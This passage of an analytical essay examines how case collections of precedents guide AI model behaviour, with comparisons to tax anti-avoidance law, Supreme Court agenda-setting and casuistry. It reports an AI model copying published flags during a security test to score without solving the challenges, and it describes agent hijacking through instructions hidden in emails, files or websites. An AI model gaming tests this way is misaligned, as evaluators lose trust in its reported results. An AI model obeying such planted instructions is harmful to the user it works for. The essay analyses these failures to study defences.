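Smyth and McKenna (2000), in *An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model*, use two definitions that don't require a complete list of kinds. The *coverage set* of a case contains the problems that the case can solve. The *reachability set* of a problem contains the cases that can solve it. A problem with an empty reachability set is a gap, and if the set has only one case, the solution depends entirely on that case being right. In their experiments, on package holidays and residential property, a case counted as solving a problem if their similarity exceeded a threshold.

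Suppose similarity runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.8. The verdict on the tobacco company's business plan has a similarity of 0.9 to a casino's request and 0.6 to a request for a cigarette campaign aimed at teenagers, so its coverage set includes the casino's request but not the campaign request. If no other case is close enough to the campaign request, that request is a gap.

To measure the coverage of a whole collection, we also need to know which problems will arise. Smyth and McKenna assume that the existing cases are a representative sample of future problems, so they check how well the cases solve each other. Leake and Wilson (2011), in *How Many Cases Do You Need?*, object that the cases may not be representative while a collection is still growing. The cases in a curated collection may never be representative. If a collection had no cases about housing, every case could still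 have a close neighbour, and the collection would appear to have no gaps. Machine-written variations make this more likely because they are close to each other.

Leake and Wilson instead generate problems at random and check whether the nearest case to each one is similar enough. The check takes little work because nobody has to solve the sampled problems. They sampled evenly across all possible problems but suggest matching the sample to actual use where possible. For example, a developer could draw 1,000 random requests from its logs. If 130 of them had no similar enough case, the collection would fail to cover about 13% of use, give or take 2 percentage points.

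Leake and Wilson also suggest counting some gaps as more serious than others. If five of the 130 requests were about overdoses, and a mistake on one of those did a hundred times as much harm as a mistake on any other request, those five would account for 80% of the weighted total (500 out of 625). They didn't test either refinement. In their experiments on four datasets, with 50 sampled problems each time, the basic method followed actual accuracy closely on two datasets after a slow start and less closely on the others. The measure that assumed the cases were representative kept rising almost linearly as the collection grew, even where accuracy had levelled off.

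The most serious weakness of any distance measure is that requests with similar wording can differ in a morally decisive way. "How do I get into my late husband's email?" and "How do I get into my ex-husband's email?" differ by one short word, so a measure based on text may well place them very close together. If the collection includes a case where the answer is to help the widow, the second request will count as covered even though the right answer may be the opposite, and the 13% would then be too low.

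This kind of error is worse than an open gap. An assistant that finds no similar case can ask a question or proceed carefully, but one that finds the widow's case has an apparent reason to help a stalker. A list of features would separate the two requests if it included whether the account's owner was dead. The opposite error is less dangerous but wasteful. A request full of slang and spelling mistakes may seem unlike a formally written precedent that settles it, so the curator seeks a verdict that the collection already contains.

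### Precedents against written rules

Chen and Zhang's *Case Law Grounding* (2025) directly compares past decisions with written rules. In one task, people or a language model decided whether to keep or remove a Reddit comment. In the other, they rated the toxicity of a social media post from 1 to 5. The right answer was whatever a particular group had decided. For comments, this was the moderators' decision in r/Games, r/Coronavirus or r/AmItheAsshole. For posts, it was the average rating, rounded to a whole number, from one of two groups of people who had seen toxic content online, one of which had also been targeted by it.

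In a study with 95 human participants, software found the 15 past comments or posts with the text most similar to each new one. A person or OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo marked which of the 15 were good precedents, and the most common decision among those became the verdict. For comparison, the judges used the community's published guidelines or a list of rules for rating toxicity.

| Group whose decisions set the standard | Gain over rules, people (points) | Gain over rules, GPT-4 Turbo (points) |
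|---|---|---|
| Raters who had not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

In four of the five groups, precedents improved accuracy by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and by 20.8 to 32.9 for the model. These gains are large, but some of the samples were small, and the biggest gain for people, in r/Coronavirus, comes from a single batch of ten comments. Chen and Zhang suggest that r/AmItheAsshole may be different because its moderators tolerate a lot, even in ambiguous cases.

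The gains depended on letting the precedents decide the verdict. Participants who had marked the precedents also gave their own verdicts, which didn't have to follow the precedents. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on rules. Oddly, in r/AmItheAsshole they were 20 points more accurate. These results don't show that seeing similar cases is enough to improve people's judgment.

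The comparison also favours precedents because both the precedents and the correct answers were past decisions by moderators, who don't always follow their published rules. This advantage is fair if the aim is to reproduce a group's unwritten norms, but it doesn't show that the group's decisions were good.

Chen and Zhang shuffled the data for each group and took 10% as precedents and another 10% for testing. Any type of comment that was common in the test was therefore likely to be about as common among the precedents. A curator who prefers famous or difficult cases creates the mismatch that this design rules out, so the experiment doesn't show how well a skewed collection would work. Chen and Zhang also chose Reddit communities without a strong tendency to keep or remove comments.

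They then simulated what would have happened if the software had retrieved fewer cases. With small retrieval windows, sometimes none of the retrieved cases had the correct decision, so even a perfect judge would have failed. Larger windows contained a correct decision more consistently. But with only two possible decisions, a large window is likely to contain the correct one by chance, even if none of its cases is a good analogy. If half of all past decisions were to remove a comment, three cases picked at random would all have the wrong decision one time in eight, and fifteen would all have it about once in 33,000.

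A collection with lopsided verdicts has to meet a higher standard. If only 5% of decisions were removals, fifteen cases picked at random would include no removal 46% of the time. A good similarity measure would do better than random picking, but the figure gives some idea of the problem that choosing balanced communities may have hidden.

The number of retrieved cases needed (the window size) also seemed to vary. In r/Coronavirus, accuracy stopped improving at about five cases, while in r/Games it was still rising at ten. Chen and Zhang hypothesize that this depends partly on how close together the past cases are and on how they are spread around the new ones. If so, a single window size could work well where cases are crowded and badly where they are sparse. They didn't test the idea, and the differences between neighbouring window sizes were not statistically significant, so there may be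 less variation to explain than appears in the graphs.

The procedure also has no way to report a gap. If the judge rejects all 15 cases, the procedure uses the nearest one anyway. That is a reasonable fallback in an experiment, but an assistant that did the same would answer its least familiar requests using precedents it had just found irrelevant. It would need another response, such as passing the request to a person.

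### What happens to rare cases

Chen and Zhang don't report accuracy separately for common and unusual comments. Asudeh and colleagues did measure accuracy on a rare group, though with criminal records instead of requests to an assistant. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether people in the COMPAS data had reoffended, and it was right about 76% of the time overall. The data included 100 Hispanic women. The researchers set aside 20 for testing and trained the classifier with none, 20, 40, 60 or all 80 of the others.

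With no Hispanic women in its training data, the classifier was right about fewer than half of the 20. Its accuracy on this group improved as the researchers added more, with smaller gains after about 40. Its overall accuracy stayed at 76%, because Hispanic women were only 1.5% of the data, and a loss of 26 points on such a small group lowers overall accuracy by about 0.4 points. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice the problem.

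The classifier's accuracy varied among the groups missing from its training data. It was 39% for women in the "other races" category and 59% for men in that category. Asudeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the men's greater similarity to people still in the data. Likewise, leaving a kind of request out of a collection of precedents should do less harm if similar requests in the collection have the same right answer.

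The test included only 20 women, so each one accounted for 5 percentage points. The classifier also had no information beyond the records it was given. A modern language model has a great deal of general knowledge to apply to an unfamiliar request, so a missing precedent may affect it much less. But it may fall back on a default that nobody chose, as the model in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment did when it told the artist to stay at home.

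A similar experiment with an AI case collection would be fairly simple. A developer could remove every precedent about guardianship of elderly relatives, for example, leave such requests in the test, and measure how far accuracy falls on those requests alone. Finding enough of these requests would be harder. The developer needs roughly 100 examples to estimate accuracy on one kind of request to within about 10 percentage points. If one in every thousand requests is of that kind, finding 100 means searching through about 100,000 random requests.

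## Why does a small gap matter when someone is looking for it?

If 99 in every 100 requests have a precedent similar enough to guide the answer, most users will rarely notice the gaps. But that figure applies to people who aren't looking for gaps. Someone who wants help with a fraud can keep rewording a refused request until one version gets through.

*Average coverage* is the share of actual requests for which the collection has a similar enough case. It equals Σ p(x)c(x), where p(x) is again the share of requests of kind x, and c(x) is 1 if the collection covers that kind and 0 otherwise. *Worst-case coverage* is the lowest value of c(x) across all possible kinds of request, however rare, so a single gap makes it 0. Since every real collection has gaps, it is more useful to estimate the chance that someone finds one in a given number of attempts.

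### Three hundred attempts

Suppose 1% of the possible ways to phrase a request fall in a gap. A user who isn't looking for the gap will land in it about once in 100 requests. If someone searching for it tries 300 phrasings, each picked independently at random, the chance that they all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This person therefore has about a 95% chance of finding the gap.

The chance of finding a gap of size g in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ. If the curator adds enough cases to shrink the gap to 0.1%, 300 attempts have only a 26% chance of finding it, but 3,000 attempts bring the chance back to 95%. A program can easily make 3,000 attempts, which would take a person a long time to type.

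Real attempts are seldom independent. The 300 phrasings might be 20 ideas, each reworded 15 times, where either every version of an idea falls in the gap or none does. The chance of success is then only 18%. Dependence can also help the searcher. If the phrasings fall into 100 equally large groups and one group is the gap, someone who tries a new group each time is certain to find it within 100 attempts, while 100 random picks would find it 63% of the time.

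The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured how repeated attempts affect the success of agent hijacking. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email, file or website, and an AI agent carries them out after reading them while working for a user. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

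If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The lower success rate measured after 25 attempts could mean that attempts tended to fail together, but differences between tasks could also explain it. If an attack worked 71% of the time on four tasks and never on the fifth, the average would be 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25, even with independent repeats. The real rates varied widely between tasks. CAISI repeated the same attacks and relied on the model's randomness to vary the results, so an attacker who changed the attack after each failure might do better.

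According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given 10 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a success rate of only about 7% per attempt is enough to produce that result. The report also found that attacks through hidden or malicious instructions had become less successful over time.

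Some searches are much larger. CAISI helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. That is about 19,000 attempts per model, which would give an 85% chance of finding a gap that affects 1 in 10,000 attempts, if the attempts were independent.

None of these figures directly measures gaps in a case collection. A model can fail to follow a clear precedent for refusing, so some attacks would succeed even if the collection had no gaps.

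### Why hostile cases are scarce

Curators mostly learn about attacks that have already happened. The version of Claude that CAISI tested was much better than its predecessor at resisting known attacks, and the strongest of those succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one set of office tasks and measured them on another, and the attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging settings. A curator with a complete collection of the known attacks would have greatly underestimated the danger.

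An attack that nobody uses today can also spread quickly. *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law* (Levmore, 1999) discusses David Weisbach's warning that the uncommon can become common in tax law, because taxpayers change their behaviour once they know the rules. Suppose 20 in every million requests to an assistant fall into a gap. If someone posts a way to exploit the gap and 5,000 people try it, such requests become about 250 times as common, and a coverage estimate from the previous month's logs would be badly out of date.

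Other cases exist but stay secret. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a warning from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that researchers who publish studies of AI assistance with weapons may inadvertently break national security laws or treaties. Governments also often classify the relevant data. The details needed to judge a weapons case may also make it dangerous to share.

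Curators also discard hostile cases because they look unrealistic. A request written to confuse a model may be so odd that no ordinary user would send it, and a crowd worker checking for details that make no sense could easily reject it. That is the right decision if the collection is meant to represent ordinary use. But attackers don't mind sounding odd, so a collection meant to help a model withstand attacks needs some cases that would otherwise count as over-coverage.

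### Should the cases be public?

The commentary that criticised the Model Spec for examples from a "most convenient world" could do so because OpenAI had published them. Publishing a collection lets people challenge its verdicts and point out that it has no cases about their work, but it also lets hostile readers find the gaps. If a public collection has 40 cases about access to a partner's accounts and none about an employee's, a hostile reader would know to try requests about an employee's accounts first.

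Levmore suggests a compromise for tax that he calls a *double blind* rule. The government writes the rule in advance but withholds part of it. For example, it might announce that profits on an asset qualify for capital gains treatment after a holding period between three months and five years, and reveal the exact period only after the tax year ends. This prevents taxpayers from planning around the exact period and the government from choosing it after seeing what they did. Anyone who wants certainty can hold the asset for five years.

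A developer could similarly publish its principles and some of its cases but hold back the rest. However, taxpayers would have to wait until the end of the year to learn the rule, whereas an attacker could learn something about the unpublished verdicts from every answer an assistant gives. Secrecy would force the attacker to search for a gap instead of reading about it, but the search might take only 300 attempts. Detecting the search would help more. Cutting the attacker off after 20 independent attempts would reduce the chance of finding the 1% gap from 95% to 18%, provided they couldn't start again.

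Secrecy about rules also affects people who aren't trying to get around them. *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach Principles of the Rule of Law?* notes that critics fault uncertain regulations for not telling people enough about what the law requires, although even very specific rules leave borderline cases. Levmore isn't sure that withholding information would be worthwhile. If it wouldn't, he suggests, planning around the rules may be annoying but not very wasteful. That is less reassuring for an AI assistant, because one dangerous answer may do more harm than many cases of tax avoidance.

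### When the model finds the gap

Training can lead a model into a gap even when no person is looking for one. Developers often train models by rewarding answers that score well. If the score comes from a fixed set of cases, a model that has learned the intended norm gets the same score as one that has learned something else but gives the same answers on those cases. Training makes whatever raises the score more likely, whether or not it follows the norm.

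CAISI documented a model using such a gap during a test. Cybench is a set of 40 security challenges in which a model proves it has succeeded by submitting a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, found a published write-up of one challenge online and submitted the flag from it. CAISI identified three such instances for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for the other models it tested, though it didn't run every model the same number of times. CAISI found them by analysing transcripts; a correct flag scores the same whether the model worked it out or copied it.

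These events happened during testing, so they show that a capable model can find a gap in a fixed test, but not that training taught it to look for one. If a developer trained a model on such challenges, copying a flag would earn the same reward as solving the problem, and the model would probably learn to copy more often. The same could happen with a collection of verdicts. For example, a model trained on cases in which every dangerous request mentions a weapon could score perfectly by refusing any request that names one, and then help with a dangerous request that doesn't.

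### How tax law deals with its gaps

British courts once largely accepted that taxpayers could exploit gaps in tax law. The *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020) from HMRC, the UK tax authority, quotes the judge Lord Clyde, who ruled in 1929 that nobody has to arrange his affairs so that the Inland Revenue can put "the largest possible shovel into his stores". Legislators can ban a scheme once they know about it, but tax planners can then look for a way around the ban.

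Tax Journal reports that Graham Aaronson, a barrister who studied tax avoidance for the Treasury, concluded that specific rules, compulsory disclosure of schemes and reading tax law in light of its purpose could not deal with some of the most egregious avoidance. Parliament introduced a general rule in 2013. Under the *General anti-abuse rule*, a tax arrangement is abusive if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Courts consider whether its results fit the policy behind the tax provisions and whether it involves contrived steps. They also consider whether it is intended to exploit shortcomings in those provisions, so deliberately looking for a gap counts against the person who finds one.

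HMRC gives the example of a company that wants to sell its losses to an unconnected company, which would use them to reduce its own tax. Specific rules prevent this, so the two companies enter into complex transactions designed to get around them. HMRC contrasts this with a hairdresser who considers tax when deciding whether to work alone, form a partnership or set up a company, all of which the law plainly allows.

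*Making tax law more certain* proposes giving principles even more authority in complex and changing areas of law. If a specific rule conflicted with an overarching principle, the principle would override it, and the rules would only help people apply the principle. The main argument for preferring principles to cases when people are looking for gaps is that a tax planner can see which schemes the cases cover and invent another, while a principle also applies to schemes nobody had thought of when it was written.

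The drawback is that honest people may not know what the principle forbids. Aaronson warned that a broad rule carried a "real risk of undermining" responsible tax planning unless people could get clearance in advance, and he recommended a narrow one. The law firm Macfarlanes was worried even by the rule that Parliament was preparing. Its paper *The GAAR* (2012), written seven months before the rule took effect, warned that a test based on reasonableness instead of artificiality could create considerable uncertainty for normal tax planning. Choi (2019), in *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law*, describes a similar problem in American anti-abuse doctrines, which traditionally weigh many facts about the taxpayer's case but ignore the statute at issue. Some judges consider the statute anyway, and the results are inconsistent. *When the IRS Prefers Not to* acknowledges that clear lines almost always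 invite new tax planning, but argues that this is better than leaving legitimate planners uncertain while enforcement against serious abuse often falls short.

The British rule protects innocent taxpayers by not applying to close cases. HMRC must show that nobody could reasonably defend the arrangement, which is much harder than showing that most people would condemn it. It must also get an opinion from an independent panel. HMRC acknowledges that this leaves some tax avoidance outside the rule.

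Explaining the principle has also required cases. HMRC's guidance includes worked examples, and the GAAR Advisory Panel publishes opinions on particular schemes. One published in August (GAAR Advisory Panel, 2026) covers arrangements that use dual payments to disguise pay, and is partly meant to help people recognise abuse. These opinions don't mark the limits of the rule, so a planner can't assume that a scheme is safe because it differs from all of them.

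An AI case collection could include a broad principle for requests that no precedent covers. Without one, the assistant needs another default. If it treats the lack of a precedent as permission, an attacker can exploit any gap. If it refuses, it may turn away many innocent people. Suppose 1% of a million requests fall in gaps, and 50 of those 10,000 are hostile. Refusing all of them would stop the 50 hostile requests but also turn away 9,950 others.

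But a principle is harder for an assistant to apply than for a tax authority. HMRC can examine the whole arrangement afterwards, cancel the tax advantage and impose a penalty. An assistant has seconds to decide from what the user has typed, and it can't take back a dangerous answer. A refused user can usually try again easily, so the principle also deters less. And if the model misapplies it to 1% of phrasings, someone with 300 independent attempts still has a 95% chance of finding a mistake.

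Levmore points out that anti-abuse rules usually work in one direction. The government may look past the form of a transaction to its substance, but taxpayers normally can't ask it to do so when that would help them. A developer could likewise let an assistant use a principle to refuse something that a precedent seems to allow, but not to allow something that a precedent forbids. Attackers then couldn't argue for an exception to a prohibition, but if the only precedent was about the stalker, the widow who needs her late husband's electricity bills couldn't either.

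The experiment by Jin and colleagues gives some direct evidence from AI. Their automated attack succeeded less often against cases than against detailed rules, which counts against the idea that written rules always hold up better under hostile pressure. But the prompt with cases also included an instruction to respect social norms and the law, which is a very broad principle, so the experiment doesn't show whether the cases would have done as well alone.

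## How does choosing cases shape norms without deciding any?

Suppose a developer asks a panel of judges how an assistant should respond to questions about locks. The questions range in risk from 0 (how a lock works) to 10 (how to open a neighbour's front door while he is away). The judges would let the assistant answer any question rated 6 or below and have it refuse the rest. They never state this as a rule, because the developer asks them only for verdicts on particular cases.

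One curator sends the judges cases at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. Another sends cases at 4, 5, 6 and 10. The assistant then copies the verdict on whichever case is nearest to a new question. It starts refusing at 5 with the first collection, halfway between 3 and 7, and at 8 with the second, halfway between 6 and 10. Although the judges made every verdict in both collections, the first assistant turns away an apprentice locksmith at 5.5 whom they would have helped, and the second helps a burglar at 7.5 whom they would have refused.

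The line's position depends on only two cases in each collection, the riskiest one the judges would answer and the least risky one they would refuse. By choosing those two, a curator can put the line anywhere from just above 3 (with cases at 0 and just above 6) to 8. A curator can move the line without meaning to. The first may have wanted clear examples, and the second may have thought the easiest questions would waste the judges' time.

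Political scientists call this kind of influence *agenda control*. *Platform Oversight in Practice* (Chala, 2026) draws on work from the 1960s that treats selection as a form of power because it determines which disputes can be decided. After picking a case, a curator also chooses how to describe it, which answers to offer and when to submit it.

### A court that picks its own questions

The US Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its cases. Schauer notes that it gave full opinions in 83 of 7,781 cases in its 2003 term, or about 1.1%. The Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025) lists 3,856 filings and 73 argued cases for the 2024 term, or about 1.9%. The two counts differ slightly in what they measure, but by either one the Court turns away at least 98 of every 100 cases.

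The Supreme Court's rules allow it to hear any case that is important enough, a standard that critics call "hopelessly indeterminate", according to the Columbia Law Review's *Supreme Court Agenda-Setting*. *Certiorari in Important Cases* (Narechania, 2022) explains that, in practice, the Court is most likely to step in when lower courts disagree about what federal law means. But *Setting the Supreme Court's Policy Agenda* (Beim and Rader, 2024) reports that two-thirds of these disagreements are never resolved, even though almost all of the unresolved ones continue to produce lawsuits. People in different parts of the country then live under different interpretations of the same federal law because the Court has declined to choose between them.

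Beim and Rader studied 119 of these disagreements to find out which ones the Court takes up. They measured how far each question divided appeals judges appointed by Democratic presidents from those appointed by Republicans. The more a question divided them, the more likely the Court was to address it. Someone who read only Supreme Court opinions would therefore overestimate how often legal questions split judges along party lines.

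The Court also chooses which questions to answer within a case. Its rules limit it to the questions in the petition and those fairly included in them. But Johnson (2022), in *The Origins of Supreme Court Question Selection*, says the Court openly adds or removes questions in some of its most consequential cases. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, for example, Mississippi's petition raised three questions about its abortion law. The Court agreed to answer only the broadest, whether every ban on elective abortion before a fetus can survive outside the womb is unconstitutional. A ruling on either of the others could have left the constitutional right to abortion in place.

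Johnson (2023), in *The Active Vices*, reports that question selection correlates strongly with narrow majorities. Choosing the question may help a bare majority get the ruling it wants, or Supreme Court justices may edit the questions more often in cases that would have divided them anyway. Schmidt (2026), in *Agenda Control and Precedent*, would require the votes of five of the nine justices, instead of the current four, to hear a case on whether to overturn a precedent.

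Justices may also avoid questions because of public opinion. *Public Opinion and Setting the Agenda on the U.S. Supreme Court* finds that they vote to hear cases in which their preferred outcome is popular and avoid those in which it isn't. If an AI company did the same, its published cases would contain few unpopular verdicts, even if its models often behaved in ways the public dislikes.

The justices decide the cases they pick, so they have more power than a curator who only submits cases to others. Their law clerks are more like such a curator. Several justices share the work of reading petitions, so one justice's clerk writes a recommendation that the others also use. *Revisiting the Influence of Law Clerks on the U.S. Supreme Court's Agenda-Setting*, by Black, Boyd and Bryan, finds that justices are more likely to follow a recommendation to hear a case if it comes from an ideologically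 close colleague's clerk. The justices seem to expect a clerk's outlook to affect the advice, and they know whose clerk wrote it. A panel judging cases for an AI collection may know nothing about the person who chose the cases.

### Half a million appeals

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It is formally independent, though Meta funds it through a trust. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions in 2024, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Some decisions cover several posts, but the Board is still far more selective than the Supreme Court.

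The Oversight Board is also more open about its criteria. Its *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024) says the Board looks for cases with "precedential impact" that matter to public debate and affect many people. It also lists seven priorities, such as elections, armed conflict and hate speech, and encourages users to consider them when they appeal. The criteria may therefore influence which appeals the Board receives as well as which ones it picks.

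The priorities favour some subjects over others. The document mentions Meta's rules on violence and incitement under five of the seven priorities, and its rules on bullying under only one. Yet bullying was the largest category among users' appeals to restore a post in 2024, at 22.3%. Chala examined 147 of the Board's decisions from 2020 to 2025 and found few about bullying. About 70% of the decisions labelled by policy concerned hate speech, dangerous organisations, or violence and incitement.

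The choice of cases also affects Meta's policies, because the Board makes policy recommendations as part of its decisions. It says that Meta has implemented, is working on or already does 74% of the 317 it has made. The Board will rarely make recommendations on a subject that rarely produces a case, so the rules people appeal against most often get little of its attention. It may have good reason to pass over bullying appeals, since a quarrel between two former friends might teach little about any other quarrel.

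The Board's choice of cases has reduced a different imbalance, between regions. In 2024, 3% of appeals came from sub-Saharan Africa and 33% from the United States and Canada. In Chala's data, sub-Saharan Africa accounts for about 12% of decisions and North America for about 16%. The years don't match exactly, but the Board has clearly taken a smaller share of its cases from the places that send the most appeals than a lottery would have.

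### The write-up comes before the verdict

*Casuistry* is moral reasoning from particular cases to new ones by analogy. Feng and colleagues recount that theologians and lawyers practised it from the fourteenth to the seventeenth century, and that modern scholars rejected it partly because it seemed easy to manipulate. It returned to medical ethics in the 1980s, when Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin argued that doctors and ethicists often agree on cases even when they disagree on theory. Critics of the revival replied that someone has to describe a case before anyone can judge it, and that the description may already favour one answer.

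Suppose an assistant receives this request: "My mother has dementia and keeps spitting out her heart tablets. How can I hide them in her food?" Someone else could describe the same household this way: "My mother is a bit forgetful and says she doesn't want her tablets any more. How can I get them into her without her noticing?" Both accounts could be accurate, but the first may lead a judge to think about a frail woman's heart, and the second about her right to refuse treatment. By choosing which facts to include, the curator strongly influences how the case is decided.

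Loretta Kopelman argued in *Case Method and Casuistry* (1994) that bias can enter when people describe, frame, select and compare cases, because each step requires a view about which features are relevant, and that view has to come from outside the case. She concluded that reasoning from cases can be useful but is no more basic than other kinds of moral reasoning. This weakens the hope that people can settle cases first and leave their theories for later.

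In *Getting Down to Cases* (1991), John Arras was more sympathetic to casuistry but also worried about how its practitioners present their material. He advised teachers to use real cases where possible and to make them long, detailed and messy. A longer description gives readers more chance to notice details the writer thought unimportant. But it is harder to anonymise and slower to judge, which is a serious drawback for a curator who needs thousands of verdicts.

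Tod Chambers treated medical ethics cases as a kind of literature in *The Fiction of Bioethics* (1999). The writer of a case chooses the narrator, where the story starts and ends, and who gets to speak, then often adopts a clinical tone that makes these choices hard to see. Chambers had earlier compared retellings of the story of Dax Cowart, a Texan whom doctors treated for severe burns in 1973 despite his demands that they let him die. Cowart survived and became a lawyer. The doctors appear to have been right if the story ends there, but the reader may be less sure if it adds that Cowart still believed they should have respected his refusal.

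A defender of casuistry can fairly reply that principles have the same problem. To apply the principle "respect a competent patient's refusal", someone must first decide whether to describe the forgetful mother as competent. But a principle leaves that description to whoever applies it, while a case collection already contains the curator's. A user in the same situation may therefore not match the precedent if they write differently from the curator.

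Outsiders can check a description only if they can see what the writer left out. According to a background document from the Oversight Board, the Board publishes its own account of a case before inviting public comments. In one of its first cases, Facebook had removed a photo of a man with a sword as a "veiled threat" against the French president. Experts told TIME they were worried about how little information the Board had released about its cases. Commenters can disagree with the Board about what should happen to a post, but they have to rely largely on the Board's account of it.

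### Which answers can the judges give?

The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do if its brakes failed and it had to kill one of two groups of people or animals. Awad and colleagues reported the results in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), which drew on almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences included sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

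Visitors had to choose one group or the other, so they couldn't say that the car should ignore people's ages. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added such an option in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), and most people chose to treat the lives equally. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government had already said that cars must not distinguish between potential victims by age or sex.

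A forced choice can make a minority view look like the majority's. Suppose that out of 100 people, 70 want the car to ignore age, 25 want it to spare the young and 5 want it to spare the old. If the only options are young and old, the 70 might choose at random and split evenly, giving 60 votes for the young and 40 for the old. A newspaper could then report that most people want cars to favour the young. If the same people could also choose to ignore age, 70 of them would.

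If everyone were indifferent to age, the votes would be close to even, so a large majority for the young shows that some people lean that way. But the two-option design can't distinguish a slight lean in people who would rather not choose by age from a firm belief that the young should come first. The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques also objected in *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019) that a car's programming is a policy for many crashes, so judgments about single crashes may be the wrong guide to it.

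The case repository on legal advice gives participants more freedom than the Moral Machine does, because crowd workers can reject all five types of response that the researchers fixed in advance. But the types combine things that a worker might want to rate separately. For example, the refusal comes with advice to see a professional, so a worker who likes the advice but not the refusal has to give both a single rating.

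OpenAI's tobacco example raises a similar issue because it gives verdicts on only two answers. A third answer might give the full plan and mention restrictions on tobacco advertising. Most readers would probably accept that answer, but the verdicts on the other two don't establish that it is acceptable.

### Which case comes first?

The order of cases matters if judges have to respect their earlier decisions. In *Do Precedents Create Rules?* (2005), Grant Lamond argued that later courts must treat a precedent as correctly decided on its facts, but may decide differently if the new facts include a good enough reason. John Horty turned this into a formal model in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011). In his model, each decision ranks the court's reason above all the considerations on the losing side, and later decisions must not contradict that ranking.

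Suppose a woman wants to get into her brother's electricity account to check a bill. She is a close relative, which is a reason to help, but her brother hasn't agreed, which is a reason to refuse. Another woman wants to get into her brother's email. The same reasons apply, but the account also contains private messages, which is a further reason to refuse. A judge who considered each request on its own would help with the bill and refuse the email.

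If the curator submits the email request first, the judge might refuse it and give only the reason that the brother hadn't agreed. In Horty's model, this ranks the missing agreement above the family tie. The electricity request involves only those two considerations, so the judge then has to refuse it too. If the curator submits the electricity request first, the judge helps, which ranks the family tie above the missing agreement. The judge can still refuse the email request later, because the private messages are another reason to refuse. The curator gives no verdicts, but the order of the cases determines whether the woman in the electricity case sees the bill.

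Whether the order of cases matters depends on the reason the judge gives. If she had mentioned the private messages when she refused the email, both orders would have led to the same two verdicts. A judge who could overrule her earlier decision would also reach the same verdicts in either order. The curator therefore has the most influence over judges who explain themselves too broadly and then feel bound by what they said.

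In the case repository, Feng and colleagues assign cases to crowd workers at random, and the workers rate them without having to fit their ratings to a ranking of reasons. A worker may still compare each case with the one before, but no curator controls the sequence. Order is more likely to matter when a company adds to its guidance over several years, because each new example has to be consistent with the existing ones.

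### Pressure from outside

Like curators and courts, the people who bring cases can control their order. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, attacked racial segregation in graduate and professional schools before it asked the Supreme Court to end segregation in schools for children. In 1950, the Court ordered the University of Texas to admit Heman Sweatt to its law school, because the separate school for black students was plainly inferior. Four years later, it relied partly on that decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*. The NAACP's lawyers had no power to decide either case, but by bringing Sweatt's first, they gave the Court a precedent to use in *Brown*.

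In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), Marc Galanter explained why some litigants can shape the law by choosing which cases to fight and others can't. A *repeat player*, such as an insurance company, has many similar disputes, while a *one-shotter*, such as a person injured in a car crash, usually has one. The injured person cares about the money, but the insurer also cares about the rule that will govern its future claims. It can therefore settle the claims that might produce a bad rule and fight those that are likely to produce a good one. Claimants have less reason to turn down a generous settlement for the sake of a rule that would mostly help other people.

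Meta is a repeat player, in Galanter's sense, before the Oversight Board. If the company changes its mind about a post after the Board selects it, the case can end in what the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* calls a summary decision, which analyses Meta's original mistake. A standard decision reviews the case in depth and makes recommendations. In 2024, 31 of the Board's 65 decisions were summary decisions. In many of these, Meta may have just noticed an obvious error. But conceding one post can also spare Meta a full review of the policy behind it, which is the kind of advantage Galanter attributes to repeat players.

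Concessions are also spread unevenly. Chala found that English-language cases were more likely to end in summary reversals, while cases in other languages were more likely to go to a full panel. The difference is uncertain because the language was unknown in 75 of the 147 decisions, and Chala counted those as English. He found no significant difference by language in who won.

Meta can also refer cases to the Board, and it made eight of the referrals in 2024. When the Board planned to start reviewing penalties on whole accounts, one of its members told Engadget that Meta was expected to refer the first case (*Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*, 2025). Choosing the first case is an advantage if later decisions have to be consistent with that one.

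Organised groups can influence selection without being parties to the dispute. *Court Procedures*, a textbook chapter on the Supreme Court, describes how interest groups filed briefs in a university admissions case before the Court agreed to hear it, which signalled that the case was important. *The Downstream Effects of Certiorari*, a study of cases from 1986 to 1993, finds that events at the selection stage affect what justices do later, including whether they write separate opinions. A hospital association could likewise press an AI company to add cases about medical advice, while patients who have each had one bad answer are unlikely to organise.

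### When is this influence objectionable?

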